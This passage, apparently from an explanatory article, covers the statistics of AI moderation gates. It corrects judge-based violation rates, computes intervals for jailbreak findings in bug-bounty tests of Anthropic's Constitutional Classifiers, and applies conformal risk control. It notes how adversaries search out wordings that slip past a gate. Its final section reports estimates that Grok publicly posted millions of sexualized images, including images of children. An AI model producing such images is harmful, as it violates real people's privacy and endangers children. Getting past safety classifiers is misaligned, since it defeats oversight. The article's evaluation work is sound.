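Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 for an allowed item. In the image example, suppose the judge labels 100,000 pictures and marks 6% as violations. People then label 1,000 of those pictures and find 12 violations, while the judge marked 60 in the same 1,000. The correction is (12 − 60) / 1,000, or −4.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.2%.

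Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method needs no separate measurement of sensitivity and specificity. It also corrects for violations that both the gate and the judge miss, because people check items that both passed. It treats the human labels as correct, though, so it can't settle disagreements between labelers.

A large supply of model labels doesn't always make the estimate more precise. These are the 95% margins of error for the two services in the example:

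| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±0.7 points |
| 1,000 human and 100,000 model labels | ±0.8 points | ±1.4 points |

For text, the model labels help as much as having more than three times as many human labels. For images, they double the margin of error, because the judge raises about 50 false alarms in every 1,000 pictures, and the chance variation in that number from sample to sample is large compared with the 12 real violations. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model labels less weight when they are unreliable. In the image example, the best weight would be about 0.18, and the model labels would then narrow the margin by only about 8% compared with human labels alone.

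### Small counts

Even with a perfect judge, chance has a large effect on small counts. The table shows how many high-risk vulnerabilities Cunningham and colleagues' paid testers found in the four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur.

| System | Findings | Attempts | Findings per million | 95% interval |
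|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Any rate between 10.0 and 20.5 per million lies inside all four intervals, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

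Intervals can overlap even when one system is better than another, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, a split of 13 to 1 or better for the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence that the newer systems are harder to break than the first is stronger when all three are combined, with 8 findings in 993,000 attempts. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. That makes it fairly likely that classifying whole exchanges helped, but there is almost no evidence about which of the three is best.

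The judge also matters a great deal because there were so few findings. One more attack with enough harmful answers to count as high-risk would have doubled the final system's rate. Language models wrote a list of key points for each forbidden question, then checked the attacker's answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards.

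The intervals are also too narrow, because the attempts were not independent. One tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a tester who finds one weakness is likely to find a similar one. If the 13 findings came from only five separate discoveries, the interval for the first system would be roughly 6 to 44 per million instead of 10 to 32.

The number of attempts also depends partly on the gate. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only attempts by users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The denominator would therefore omit attempts by a tester who rarely triggered the gate.

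The four tests also differed in ways unrelated to the gate. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with the scoring lists, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made it easier to find vulnerabilities, so the newer systems may be better than the comparison suggests. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

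### When testers find nothing

The true violation rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3 / n after n attempts with no success.

No tester found an attack on the final system that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. With 198,000 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 / 198,000, or about 15 successes per million attempts, and a determined attacker with automated tools could make a million attempts.

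The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. For the two-stage cascade, no tester in the reward program found an attack that got the system to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. The rule of three would put the upper limit at about 5 per million. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program did find universal attacks, which work across most questions in a subject. These experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, so their attempts were not like those in the test.

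### Conformal risk control

An operator may prefer to set a limit on misses in advance. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with few assumptions about the gate or the scores. The operator collects n labeled violations and chooses α, the highest acceptable miss rate. If the gate misses k of the n violations at a given threshold, the threshold is acceptable when

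(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The operator uses the highest acceptable threshold, so that the gate blocks as few harmless requests as possible. With 999 violations and an α of 5%, the gate may miss at most 49 of them, because (49 + 1) / (999 + 1) is exactly 5%. The 1 added to the 49 allows for the possibility that the gate misses the next violation too. For an α of 0.1%, the operator needs a minimum of 999 violations, and the gate may miss none of them.

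The method then guarantees that the next violation gets through with probability at most α. It also works for other losses, such as a severity score, as long as the loss has a maximum and never increases when the gate becomes stricter.

The guarantee limits the average miss rate, taken over all the sets of violations the operator might have collected and over all types of violation. A gate that misses 1% of insults and 41% of weapon requests meets a 5% limit if nine in ten violations are insults and the rest are weapon requests. The guarantee also applies only to violations as the labelers identified them, so if the judge that chose the 999 examples overlooks some types of violation, the guarantee doesn't cover those types.

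The guarantee also requires the next violation to be exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. A change in traffic breaks this condition. If a school service sets its threshold on English messages and then opens to Tamil speakers, the old examples aren't a reliable guide to the new messages. The guarantee doesn't hold until the operator collects new examples and resets the threshold.

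An adversary deliberately breaks the condition by looking for a request that the gate misses, rather than drawing one at random from past violations. Even if each wording had only an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or share the successful wording, and the gate may miss it nearly every time.

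### The estimate of Grok's sexualized images

A random sample works much better when the thing being counted is common. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, often to undress them, and Grok posted the results publicly. In January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

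The center, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in that time, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 65% of the sampled images were sexualized, and 101 were sexualized images of children. Those 101 scale up to an estimated 23,338 among all 4.6 million images, the total in a table that The Decoder published.

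The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the main figure, whose 95% interval is about 2.96 to 3.02 million. The interval for images of children, about 19,000 to 28,000, is wider relative to the estimate because that estimate is based on only 101 images.

Classification errors add more uncertainty. Engadget reports that the center used an AI tool to identify the sexualized images. The tool's reported F1 was 95%, which is compatible with a true total of 2.7 to 3.3 million. A spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). That could mean that people looked at all 20,000 images or checked some of the tool's decisions.

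The definition matters most. The center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear on a beach could count.

A separate estimate was considerably lower. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a New York Times analysis of 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexualized images of women. The center's estimate also covers men and children, and the two teams used different classifiers.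 The gap of 24 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but both estimates support the conclusion that Grok made sexualized images on a huge scale.

AI Forensics, another research group, examined 20,000 Grok images from an overlapping period, December 25 to January 1. Of the images that showed people, 55% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. The group confirmed its proportions by examining 100 images by hand, but a sample that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. To find images of children, it first selected the 2% of images in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger, then examined those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. This count would omit any image in which the first step judged a child to be older, just as a review of flagged requests misses the requests the gate accepted. This may partly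 explain why the group found 30 such images and the center 101, although the dates and definitions also differ.

Neither X nor xAI appears to have disputed the methods. They did not respond to the Times, and xAI sent AFP an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and his appeal against the dismissal of that case was pending as of January, according to Conger and colleagues.

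The center did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell which images were altered photographs of real people and which Grok had generated from a text description alone. AFP noted that the report didn't include a count of images made without the subject's consent. By June, more than 100 campaigners and organizations were citing "3 million non-consensual sexualised images" in a joint statement, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Many of the images were clearly non-consensual, and some of the women in them said so publicly, but the number can't be determined from the sample.
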